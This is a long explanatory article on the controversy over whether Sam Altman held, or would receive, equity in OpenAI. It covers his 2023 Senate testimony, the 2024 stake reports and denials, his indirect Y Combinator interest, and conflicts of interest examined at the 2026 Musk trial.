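# The dispute over Sam Altman's possible equity in a restructured OpenAI

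## OpenAI's structure and the September 2024 reports of a stake for Altman

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive and one of its founders, says he holds no direct equity, or ownership share, in the company. In late September 2024, two news agencies reported that he might soon receive equity as part of a plan to restructure OpenAI. One said the stake under discussion was 7%, worth more than $10 billion. Altman and Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, quickly disputed parts of the reports.

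Chief executives routinely hold shares in their companies, but a possible stake for Altman became a public controversy because he had told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and because the company answered to a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 without giving him shares, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Receive No Stake in OpenAI’s New Structure* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In May 2026 Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

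### The nonprofit and the capped-profit company

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody could hold equity in it. The founders saw this as a strength because they wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase TechCrunch quoted in March 2019, when OpenAI changed course.

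OpenAI changed its structure because of the cost of computing. OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it wanted to attract employees with "startup-like equity". It set up a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company, meaning a for-profit arm with a ceiling on returns. The nonprofit kept control as the general partner, which runs the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on the profits but no say in control. Their paperwork began with a warning, in a large purple box, that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result.

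OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, the cap would affect an investor who put in $10 million only after that investment had earned $1 billion, and any further returns would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each partner and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Equity in OpenAI therefore existed from 2019, and it resembled startup shares in most respects unless the company became enormously successful.

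The structure later gained more layers. By September 2024, according to Hays (2024), the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled the for-profit entity that took money from outside investors such as Microsoft. Employees and investors held their equity through Aestas, LLC, which Fortune China (2024) found listed as an affiliate in the nonprofit's tax filing.

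Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the partners' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts to investors and employees. In March 2019, three of the board's eight members were employees: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The rule therefore allowed all three to own equity, provided that none of the other five did. Sutskever, who has since left, told a court in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

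### Why Altman held no shares

Altman has said that he took no stake because the board needed a majority of disinterested directors, those with no financial interest in the company. He has also said that he did not need the money. Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that, at a conference in June 2023, Altman spoke of having "enough money" and listed what he got from the job instead, such as influence and "an interesting life". He added that he had wondered whether to take a single share so that people would stop asking.

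The first reason fits the written rule, but the rule did not require him to abstain. His abstention made a disinterested majority easier to keep, and it preserved his own vote on payouts. That majority was even easier to keep by 2024, when the board had nine members. OpenAI classed eight of them as independent in its tax return, but independence on that form does not mean owning no shares, so the return does not show how many directors had a stake. If Altman had taken one, the board would have lost its disinterested majority only if at least four of the other eight also had stakes.

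Altman's salary was also small. He received $76,001 in 2023 and $73,546 in 2022, according to *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows* (Carson and Metz, 2024). Altman has described his pay as whatever the minimum for health insurance is. These totals include benefits. Tax data published by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, divides the 2022 total into $62,400 of pay and $11,146 of other compensation. For 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists $65,638 of pay and $48,036 of other compensation, or $113,674 in total. Taylor received $140,000 that year as a director, for an average of five hours a week. None of these figures is evidence about shares, since the 2023 filing excludes equity-based pay.

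Founders who hold no equity in the company they run are rare in Silicon Valley. In *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024), the venture capitalist Karthee Madasamy said that the odd thing was Altman's lack of a stake up to then, not the prospect of his receiving one. Founders normally start with a large stake, which shrinks as a percentage when new investors come in, even while its value grows. Mark Zuckerberg still owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. Jody Thelander, who runs a firm that collects data on pay at private companies, put the median stake at around 6.5% for male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million. By that measure, the reported 7% for Altman was close to the norm. The timing was different, because he would have received in one grant, at a very high valuation, what other founders hold from the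 beginning.

### What Reuters and Bloomberg reported

News of a restructuring came out before the question of equity arose. On 13 September 2024, Hays reported, citing two people familiar with the exchange, that Altman had told staff the company would move away from nonprofit control, probably the following year. He gave them no details of what would replace it.

On Wednesday 25 September, the day OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced that she was leaving, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) described a plan to turn the core business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's board would no longer control the business, but the nonprofit would continue to exist and hold a minority stake. OpenAI was also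 trying to remove the cap on investors' returns, and Altman would receive equity for the first time. The story was public by 6:05 pm Eastern time, when Semafor's *OpenAI to restructure as for-profit, giving Sam Altman equity stake* (2024) summarised it, although some later coverage dates it to the Thursday.

Reuters relied on "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. It stated firmly that Altman "will" receive equity, but this was part of a plan that was still unfinished. Lawyers and shareholders were still working on it, the timetable was uncertain, and Reuters could not establish how much Altman would get. Reuters also noted that any change to the corporate structure needed the approval of the nonprofit's nine-person board.

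Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Altman. Its story, which InvestmentNews ran in full as *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit entity, 7% stake for Sam Altman* (2024), credited Reuters with the earlier report and, like Reuters, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg was more cautious than Reuters about how far the plans had progressed. It said OpenAI was "considering" becoming a public benefit corporation and had not set a timeline, and that the stake was still under negotiation and "could change or not materialize". Bloomberg Law's copy, *OpenAI Discusses Giving Altman 7% Stake in For-Profit Shift* (2024), is a fourth update, stamped 7:37 pm UTC on 26 September, or early afternoon in San Francisco. The InvestmentNews version mentions that day's staff meeting as still to come, so the 7% figure was circulating before Altman answered questions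 about it.

The two stories agree that equity for Altman was part of the restructuring talks. Readers could not know whether the agencies had spoken to different people, so it is hard to judge how much their agreement strengthens the claim. The 7% figure comes only from Bloomberg's sources.

The plan Reuters reported would also remove much of Altman's stated reason for owning no equity. He had said he abstained so that the body controlling the company would have a disinterested majority, and under the plan that body would lose control.

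### What 7% would have been worth

OpenAI was then trying to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, which would have made a 7 per cent stake worth $10.5 billion. According to *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday* (Smith, 2024), Forbes and Bloomberg put Altman's fortune, not counting OpenAI, at between $1 billion and $2 billion. The stake would therefore have been worth at least five times everything else he owned. At the $14 billion valuation that Reuters gives for 2021, the same percentage would have been worth just under $1 billion.

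The $10.5 billion is a value on paper, before dilution, tax or vesting. Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. Its effect here depends on whether the $150 billion valuation included the money raised in the funding round, which neither agency reported. Suppose Altman had received 7% just before the round. If the valuation excluded the new money, his share would have dropped to about 6.7% of a company worth $156.5 billion, which is still $10.5 billion. If it included the new money, his 7% would have been a share of $143.5 billion, or a little over $10 billion. Tax could have taken a large part of a grant made as pay. With vesting, the usual practice of releasing shares over several years of service, he would have owned little of the grant at first. If the grant had been options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, he would have profited only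 from growth above that price.

The valuation was provisional. Reuters wrote that OpenAI "could be worth" $150 billion after the restructuring, while the company was also trying to lift the cap on returns. The price investors were discussing therefore depended at least partly on the reorganisation that was supposed to give Altman his stake.

### The denials

OpenAI first responded with a spokesperson's statement, which both agencies printed. The spokesperson said that the company remained "focused on building AI that benefits everyone" and was working with its board, and that the nonprofit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist". The statement did not address the equity claim, and OpenAI had given Hays the same statement on 13 September, twelve days before anyone reported a stake. Reuters had also written that the nonprofit would continue to exist, but reported that it would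 lose control, which the statement did not mention.

Altman spoke twice on Thursday 26 September, once in an interview at a technology conference in Turin. There he called most of the press reports he had seen linking the week's executive departures to the restructuring "just totally wrong". He acknowledged that the board had been thinking about restructuring for almost a year.

Equity came up later that day at a video meeting for all staff, according to one unnamed attendee cited in *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*, a CNBC report published by NBC Boston. The attendee said Altman denied that there were plans for him to receive a "giant equity stake", called that information "just not true", and said, "There are no current plans here." Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, both told staff that investors had raised concerns about his having no equity.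 Like the reports it answered, the denial became public through anonymous sourcing, but its sourcing was thinner, since Reuters and Bloomberg had each cited more than one person.

Taken at face value, Altman's remark that there were no current plans for him to have equity contradicts Reuters, which had reported that he would receive it. The remark conflicts less directly with Bloomberg's report of a discussion that might come to nothing, since a company can discuss a stake without planning to grant one. Altman's denial of a "giant" stake leaves open a smaller one, though his remark about current plans, as the attendee reported it, applied to a stake of any size. Some coverage dropped these qualifications. Smith's article, for example, has a note that it now includes Altman's denial "that he is getting an equity stake", with no mention of size or current plans.

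Taylor's statement is the best evidence of the three, because he made it on the record and as chair of the board, which would have to make the decision. He told CNBC and Fortune that the directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would help the company and its mission, but that "no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made." When Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) asked OpenAI about equity for Altman for the article *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*, a spokesperson pointed to Taylor's statement.

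Taylor clearly denied that there had been a decision, which undercuts the firm "will" in Reuters' report. His denial weakens the rest of that report less, since it had called the plan unfinished and subject to the board's approval. His account is also in tension with the 7% figure from Bloomberg's sources, but both could have been right. Taylor was describing the board's discussions, while Bloomberg wrote that "OpenAI" was discussing 7%, without saying who in or around the company was doing so. Executives, lawyers or prospective investors could have discussed a percentage that never reached the directors. An unnamed source told Goldman and colleagues that investors were "pushing hard" for Altman to have a stake and that he was resisting. That would fit the figure having come from investors, though no one has shown that it did. If Bloomberg's sources meant the board, either they or Taylor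 were mistaken.

Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed giving Altman equity, and no one at OpenAI denied it. His statement and Altman's are compatible but very different in emphasis. An employee who heard only "just not true" could have left the meeting believing that the press had invented the idea, when the directors had been considering it. The word "current" also limited Altman's denial to that moment. A former employee, speaking to Goldman and colleagues, guessed that Altman wanted the new structure to settle first and would then let the board and shareholders decide what he should receive.

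## Altman's 2023 statement that he had no equity

Altman made the statement on 16 May 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises the AI industry.

### The exchange with Senator Kennedy

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable AI systems, a set of safety standards, and independent audits. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules himself, Altman said, "I love my current job."

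Kennedy then suggested that Altman made a lot of money and asked, "Do you?" Altman started to say that he made none, then corrected himself and said, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy answered, "Really?" and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman said, "I'm doing this cuz I love it," and Kennedy ended his questions.

Kennedy asked about income, and Altman brought up equity himself to explain why he was not making much. Neither man defined the term. The exchange was light in tone, but it was formal testimony, and Marcus later wrote that the witnesses were under oath.

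Journalists took the answer as a sign that Altman was not motivated by money. Kasperowicz (2023) reported it without qualification for Fox News the same day in *OpenAI CEO Altman politely declines job as top AI regulator*, alongside the remark about doing the job for love. Vox Media wrote in a 2024 article that Altman had "reassured Congress he had no equity in the company", and mentioned alongside this the nonprofit board's authority to change course if OpenAI strayed from its mission.

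Even if Altman had no equity at all, that would have ruled out only one motive. In March 2023, Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and was Altman's mentor, gave the New York Times two explanations for why Altman would work on something that would not make him richer. Robison quotes Graham as saying that people often do so "once they have enough money" and that Altman "likes power".

### Direct equity and indirect interests

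The accuracy of Altman's answer depends on what "equity" covers. Direct equity means shares or units in OpenAI that Altman held in his own name or that OpenAI granted him. An indirect interest is a stake in another entity, such as an investment fund, that owns part of OpenAI. Someone with an indirect interest usually cannot vote the OpenAI shares or decide when to sell them, but still gains if the company's value rises.

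The evidence supports Altman's statement if he meant direct equity. Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that he had repeatedly denied having a direct stake. Elon Musk was suing him at the time, and Musk's lawyers, who had a strong reason to look for a direct stake, challenged him over an indirect interest instead. But the statement was wrong if it meant that he had nothing to gain from a rise in OpenAI's value, because he had an interest through Y Combinator.

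### Whether the 2024 reports contradicted the testimony

Taken literally, Altman's answer does not conflict with the reports of September 2024. He told Kennedy "I have no equity", in the present tense, and made no promise about the future. Sixteen months later, Reuters reported that he would receive equity for the first time, which implies that he had none before. If OpenAI had given him the 7% stake that Bloomberg described, his 2023 statement would have become outdated, but it would still have been true when he made it.

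Altman said he had no equity when a senator asked whether he was getting rich, at a hearing where he was also recommending rules for his own industry. The case against him is that anyone who found his advice more credible because he had no shares would have reason to feel misled if he later accepted a multibillion-dollar stake, even though the statement was true when he made it. Vox Media's word "reassured" fits this reading, since a reassurance is of little use if it can stop being true without notice.

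This is a fair objection to a future grant, but it does not show that the testimony was untruthful. Altman usually explained his lack of equity by the need for a disinterested board majority, which depended on a structure that could change. But he did not give Kennedy that explanation. A senator who heard only "I'm doing this cuz I love it" would have attributed the arrangement to Altman's character and had less reason to expect it to end.

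### What Altman had disclosed about Y Combinator

The Y Combinator interest is a more serious problem for the testimony because it already existed when Altman testified. He was leading Y Combinator when he co-founded OpenAI, and later left to run OpenAI full-time.

Altman discussed the interest publicly. At the June 2023 conference, five weeks after the hearing, he repeated that he had no stake in OpenAI. Robison reported that he stood to gain only an "immaterial" fraction of his initial investment through Y Combinator. She wrote that Altman had given the same answer to the New York Times in March. If so, the interest was public at least six weeks before he testified. Her summary merges the two occasions, though, so it is less certain that he used the word "immaterial" or gave as much detail in March.

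An earlier disclosure to a national newspaper would be strong evidence against the idea that Altman set out to hide the interest from the Senate. His answer to Kennedy would still be incomplete, since nothing in the exchange suggests that Kennedy had read the interview. The interest was also not widely known. Marcus, who had sat beside Altman at the hearing and followed the industry closely, wrote in December 2023 that he had learned of it only "after poking around".

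Marcus called Altman's answer "only half the truth". He accepted that, as far as he knew, Altman had no direct equity, but argued that the indirect stake "should have been disclosed" and that Altman must have known about it because he had run both organisations. Marcus was writing shortly after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" and then taken him back. He presented the omission as support for the directors' complaint, but did not show that they had the Senate answer in mind.

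In a footnote, Marcus reported that OpenAI described the holding as a "small investment", and he called on Altman and the company to disclose what the holding was worth. He guessed at least "many tens of millions" of dollars. OpenAI's description does not rule that out, because a small early investment can later be worth a great deal.

### The cross-examination of May 2026

Altman was questioned about the omission under oath on 12 May 2026, in federal court in Oakland, California. Musk was suing him, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, spent much of his cross-examination on Altman's honesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo challenged Altman for telling the Senate that he had no equity without disclosing his indirect interest.

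AIChief, a website about AI, reports the exchange in more detail. Molo said Altman had not told the Senate about "an interest in OpenAI through a share in a Y Combinator fund". Altman agreed that he had not mentioned it. He was a limited partner in the fund, meaning he invested money but did not manage it. He said people understood "what it means to be a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy "a very sophisticated investor".

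Altman's defence has some merit, because people who invest in funds do not normally say that they own equity in every company those funds hold, and many could not name them all. But this holding was not obscure to Altman, who had run the firm behind the fund and was chief executive of the company it had invested in. According to Robison, he had also mentioned the interest to a reporter in March. That disclosure helps him against a charge of concealment, but it makes it harder to argue that the interest was too ordinary to bring up.

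The wording of Kennedy's question strengthens Molo's retort. Kennedy asked whether Altman made a lot of money, and an indirect interest is relevant to that however he holds it. An answer about direct holdings might have been reasonable if Kennedy had asked which shares Altman owned. One more sentence, like the one Altman gave the conference in June, would have made his answer complete.

Molo suggested that Altman meant to mislead the Senate, but none of this establishes that he did. When Molo named people and government bodies to whom he believed Altman had lied, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", as Tech Brew reported. Altman had conceded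 the omission, so on this point only his intent remained in dispute. The jury later sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable mission, and the verdict did not decide whether his Senate answer was candid.

Some coverage blurred the distinction between direct equity and an indirect interest, which is central to the argument. Tech Brew wrote that Altman had testified to having no equity stake "when, it now appears, he did". The interest he confirmed in court was indirect, and he had described it publicly almost three years earlier.

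### How a tiny percentage can be worth millions

Whether the omission mattered depends partly on how much the interest was worth. The best-known estimate of Y Combinator's holding comes from John Gruber (2026) of the technology blog Daring Fireball, who put it at about 0.6% of OpenAI, worth more than $5 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. Gruber attributed the figure to one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors, so it may be second-hand.

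Gruber was writing mainly about Graham, whom journalists had quoted on whether Altman could be trusted. Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, are two of Y Combinator's four founding partners. Gruber argued that reporters who quote Graham as a character reference should disclose Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI.

Neither Gruber nor the reports of the trial give Altman's share of the Y Combinator fund, so any estimate of his interest depends on an assumed share. The table below uses hypothetical shares of 1% and 5%. The calculations are based on the assumptions that the fund holds all of Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI and that the stake was 0.6% throughout. They don't account for the fund managers' fees or the limits on investors' returns that applied until 2025.

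| OpenAI's valuation | Y Combinator's 0.6% | Altman's part, if he had 1% of the fund (hypothetical) | Altman's part, if he had 5% of the fund (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 billion (June 2023) | $162 million | $1.6 million | $8.1 million |
| $86 billion (December 2023) | $516 million | $5.2 million | $25.8 million |
| $852 billion (May 2026) | $5.1 billion | $51 million | $256 million |

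If Altman held 1% of the fund, he would have an interest in 0.006% of OpenAI. If he held 5%, his interest would be 0.03%, less than one two-hundredth of the 7% that Bloomberg reported. Though small as percentages, these interests would be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the 2026 valuation.

The 2023 amounts in the top row are less than 1% of Altman's estimated fortune of $1 billion to $2 billion outside OpenAI, so "immaterial" would have been a fair description. At the 2026 valuation, the same 5% share would be worth at least an eighth of that fortune. Altman could therefore have described the interest accurately in 2023 and still have had a large sum at stake by the time Molo questioned him.

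Marcus's guess is hard to reconcile with these figures unless Altman's share of the fund was large. For his stake to be worth $50 million at the $86 billion valuation, he would have needed almost 10% of the fund. He would have needed less if Y Combinator owned more of OpenAI in 2023 than it does now, which is likely, because OpenAI has since issued many new shares. Marcus also described Altman as owning part of Y Combinator itself, whereas AIChief, in its account of the trial, described him as an investor in one of the firm's funds. Part-owners of an investment firm can receive a share of the profits on other people's money, so the two kinds of stake could be worth very different amounts.

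### The OpenAI Startup Fund

When Altman testified in May 2023, he also legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which belonged to neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). OpenAI had launched the fund in late 2021 to invest in other AI companies. By that month, it had $175 million in commitments, and its investments included the video editor Descript and the legal tool Harvey. Microsoft was among the fund's outside investors.

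OpenAI told Axios that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the easiest way to start quickly, given the company's structure, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. Axios noted that the arrangement had already lasted well over a year. It also asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if the board had not reinstated him in November 2023, but got no answer. By April 2024 he had transferred control to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage the fund since 2021. The fund then had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder.

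At the trial, Altman said that he had never received any money from the fund. According to Elizabeth Lopatto (2026), who covered his testimony for The Verge, he explained that he had temporarily served as its general partner, the role that controls a fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity. He said the job would have caused problems for a colleague who had some.

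Altman's ownership of the fund does not make his Senate answer false, because the fund invested in other companies and gave him no part of OpenAI. It does raise a question about what he told his board. The website Rude Vulture, a weak source for such a claim, cites deposition testimony from Musk's lawsuit that directors learned who owned the fund only in the "back-and-forth" after entrepreneurs and investors had questioned one of them, Adam D'Angelo, about possible conflicts of interest.

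### The equity interests Altman gave to employees

A remark Altman made at the trial could suggest that he once owned part of OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government, he told the jury that he donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started, and then gave employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. The report dates these gifts to OpenAI's early days but does not name the companies involved.

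The gifts were probably stakes in other companies. OpenAI had no equity to give away before 2019, and Altman, a startup investor who ran Y Combinator, would have had interests in many other businesses. If some of the gifts were OpenAI units given after 2019, he would once have been a direct owner, and Reuters would have been wrong to describe the proposed stake as his first. His answer to Kennedy would still have been accurate about direct equity if he had given away all the units by May 2023.

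## Whether a stake would have been a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when private gain could sway a decision they have a duty to make in someone else's interest, whether or not it does. A breach of duty is an act, such as approving a bad deal for one's own profit or hiding an interest from the board. A director who has a conflict can declare it and step aside without breaching any duty. OpenAI never granted Altman the stake that the press reported in 2024, so the question is whether accepting it would have given him a conflict, and whether the board could have managed that conflict.

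### Three separate conflicts

The debate about Altman's money involves three separate conflicts of interest. The first arose from the restructuring, because Altman was helping to design a company in which he might receive shares. Share-based pay would have created a second for as long as he held the shares, because he would have gained from growth and profit while serving a mission that might require OpenAI to give up some of both. The third comes from his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, and he has it without owning any OpenAI equity.

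A board can exclude a director from a single decision, such as whether to grant him shares. But recusal does little about the conflict that comes with share-based pay, because a chief executive still has to run the company every day.

### The law on insiders' gains from charities

US law lets charities pay their leaders well and do business with them, within limits. Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes "excess benefit" transactions, in which an insider gets more value from a charity than they give in return. The insider owes 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they do not correct the transaction in time. The law presumes pay is reasonable if people without a conflict approve it in advance, rely on data about comparable pay, and record their reasons.

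The reported 7% was close to the median for founders of well-funded companies, which would have helped OpenAI defend it. The board would still have had to explain why Altman's work was worth about $10.5 billion when he was already doing the job for a small salary. It is also unclear whether the tax would have applied. It covers benefits that come through a business the charity controls, but for a partnership, "control" means owning more than half of the profits or capital, and a nonprofit can run a partnership while owning less than that.

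OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Delaware law does not void a transaction merely because a director gains from it, if disinterested directors who know the facts approve it in good faith, or if it is fair to the corporation. Not for Private Gain (2025) argued that, for a charity, even a transaction approved by disinterested directors is not binding if it clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets. Law professors, Nobel laureates, former OpenAI employees and others signed this open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

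### The case against a stake

Critics of the restructuring wrote mostly about larger matters than Altman's possible stake. In autumn 2024, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen cited the Reuters report on his equity in a footnote, but asked the attorneys general to focus on control of advanced AI and on the value of the nonprofit's assets, which it put well above $30 billion. *Not for Private Gain* noted that Altman had denied the 7% figure, and asked whether any director would receive equity in the new company. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) announced a collection of documents the group had compiled with the Midas Project, another watchdog. The collection's material on conflicts dealt mainly with directors' outside investments.

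Together, these objections suggest the following argument. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board, which owed its duty to the mission. The restructuring would lift the limits on profit and reward him with shares, so the prospect of those shares could sway his judgement about price, control and safety.

Altman sat on the board, and the duty to the mission is clear because OpenAI's articles of incorporation rule out working for "the private gain of any person". But that rule does not forbid paying people in shares, which OpenAI had done since 2019. The signatories themselves accepted that the board could consider investors' and employees' interests when doing so advanced the mission. Taylor had described the board's discussions of equity for Altman in similar terms.

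The premise about the reward was the weakest in 2024. Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking to remove the profit cap, but Altman and Taylor disputed that there was any plan or decision to give Altman shares, so the argument applied to a proposal that might never be made.

If the board had granted Altman equity, he would have had a strong personal interest in the price the nonprofit received for its rights. The nonprofit was going to exchange those rights for a minority stake, and a larger stake for the nonprofit meant less for everyone else. As a director of the nonprofit, Altman should have wanted its stake to be larger. Suppose the nonprofit was due to receive 25% of a company worth $150 billion, and Altman 7%. If the nonprofit negotiated its share up to 35% and the other owners gave up shares in proportion, Altman's stake would fall to about 6.1%, and he would lose about $1.4 billion.

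Altman would have had a similar financial interest in decisions about control and safety. *Not for Private Gain* points out that OpenAI's published plan put no dollar value on the nonprofit's control of the business, and shareholders would gain if the nonprofit gave up that control cheaply. Delaying a risky model might serve the mission but lower the company's value. A 5% fall in a $150 billion valuation would have cost a 7% owner $525 million on paper.

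A potential stake is enough to establish a conflict of interest, because a conflict requires only that the money could sway Altman. It does not show that he would have decided differently without the stake. He supported restructuring anyway, and OpenAI completed it in 2025 without giving him any shares.

### Whether independent directors could have decided

The other directors could arguably have decided without Altman, since OpenAI's 2019 rule already barred directors with a stake from voting on such conflicts. Not for Private Gain quotes Altman's written testimony for the 2023 Senate hearing, in which he said that most of the board was independent and that "independent directors do not hold equity in OpenAI."

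However, the 2019 rule applied only to directors who held stakes, and in 2024 Altman held none. Read literally, it would have let him vote on a restructuring that was about to give him one. Ordinary conflict-of-interest practice would have required him to step aside. OpenAI had not said publicly which directors were taking part in the decision, so the signatories asked the attorneys general to find out.

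Critics also doubted that the other directors were independent enough. In a later letter, Public Citizen called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business. That description is hard to reconcile with the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, though most of the directors who dismissed him had left by the time of the restructuring talks. A more modest objection is that a chief executive who recuses himself from the vote may already have shaped the plan, the forecasts and the choice of advisers.

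Whether OpenAI's directors are independent remains an open question under the new structure. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general require a conflict-of-interest policy and a compensation committee of independent directors, according to the coalition's September update, Not for Private Gain (2026). But the board itself decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Two directors who joined after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. A customer relationship is a weaker tie than owning OpenAI shares, but the coalition wants OpenAI to disclose which directors it counts as independent and why.

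Disinterested directors could therefore have set the grant's size and terms without Altman and taken separate advice on what the nonprofit was owed. This would not have removed the later conflict, because he would still have been making decisions about safety and growth as a major shareholder.

### The case for a stake

Investors see that lasting financial interest as an advantage. Goldman and colleagues reported in September 2024 that investors want founders to have "skin in the game", so that a chief executive gains when the company's value rises and loses when it falls. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, told them, "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest." According to their unnamed source, Altman answered that people who did not understand his intrinsic motivation to reach helpful advanced AI should not invest.

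OpenAI's staff already held equity, so a stake for Altman would have extended a conflict of interest the company had already accepted. The rule barring directors with a financial stake from voting on payouts was written for this situation. But Altman had more power than other employees, and a 7% stake would have been far larger than almost anyone else's.

The argument that equity aligns a chief executive's interests with those of shareholders is strongest in an ordinary company, where directors serve the shareholders. OpenAI's founders had chosen a nonprofit to avoid that obligation. Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Goldman and colleagues that investors and company leaders might begin to put financial returns ahead of the long-term consequences for society. She and Harrison were describing the same incentive, and whether it is desirable depends on how far OpenAI's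 chief executive should serve its investors.

Another argument for a stake is that a leader without shares keeps his wealth in other investments, and may be tempted to use the company to increase their value.

### Altman's investments in OpenAI's business partners

During Altman's cross-examination in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Molo showed the jury a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. Together, the holdings were worth more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The technology news site GeekWire reported that Altman confirmed he owned about a third of Helion, a fusion energy company. The table gives the main holdings, with figures from Reuters and GeekWire.

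| Company | Business | Value of Altman's stake, end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Fusion power | About $1.7 billion | Agreement on future power in 2024; second agreement in March 2026 |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Cerebras | Computer chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
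| Reddit | Social media | None; he had sold his shares | $200 million data deal in 2024 |

Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024, a few months before the data deal. The other four companies on the list were Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio.

Most of the money is in Helion, whose valuation has risen quickly. The court figure relies on a valuation of $5.4 billion, which implies that Altman owned about 31% of the company. In June 2026 Helion raised money at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026). If Altman kept his shares, they were then worth more than $4.5 billion.

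These holdings support the claim that having no equity in OpenAI did not free Altman from financial conflicts, but they do not show that equity would have solved the problem. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, Altman's 31% of Helion would gain about $31 million and a 7% stake in OpenAI would lose $7 million, leaving him about $24 million ahead. Overpaying would stop being profitable for him only if his share of OpenAI were at least as large as his share of Helion. The argument for equity is stronger for Cerebras, where his share is tiny and a 7% stake in OpenAI would easily outweigh it.

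### What his recusals covered

Altman testified that he did not sign OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Helion and was "recused from it on both sides". He also said that OpenAI had never bought any power from Helion. The Mendocino Voice reported his broader defence that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*, Taylor supported him in court, calling him "transparent" and saying he had stayed out of the Helion discussions.

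Altman's own testimony suggests a narrower recusal. He told Molo that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. Altman chaired Helion's board until March 2026. He had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022, and had vouched for it as a good deal. He also agreed that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. He could therefore have stayed out of the final decision and still strongly influenced whether OpenAI considered Helion at all.

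Altman took part in negotiating the Reddit deal. He said that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve any final terms. Altman called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Independent approval is a safeguard, but recusal normally means staying out of the negotiation as well as the vote.

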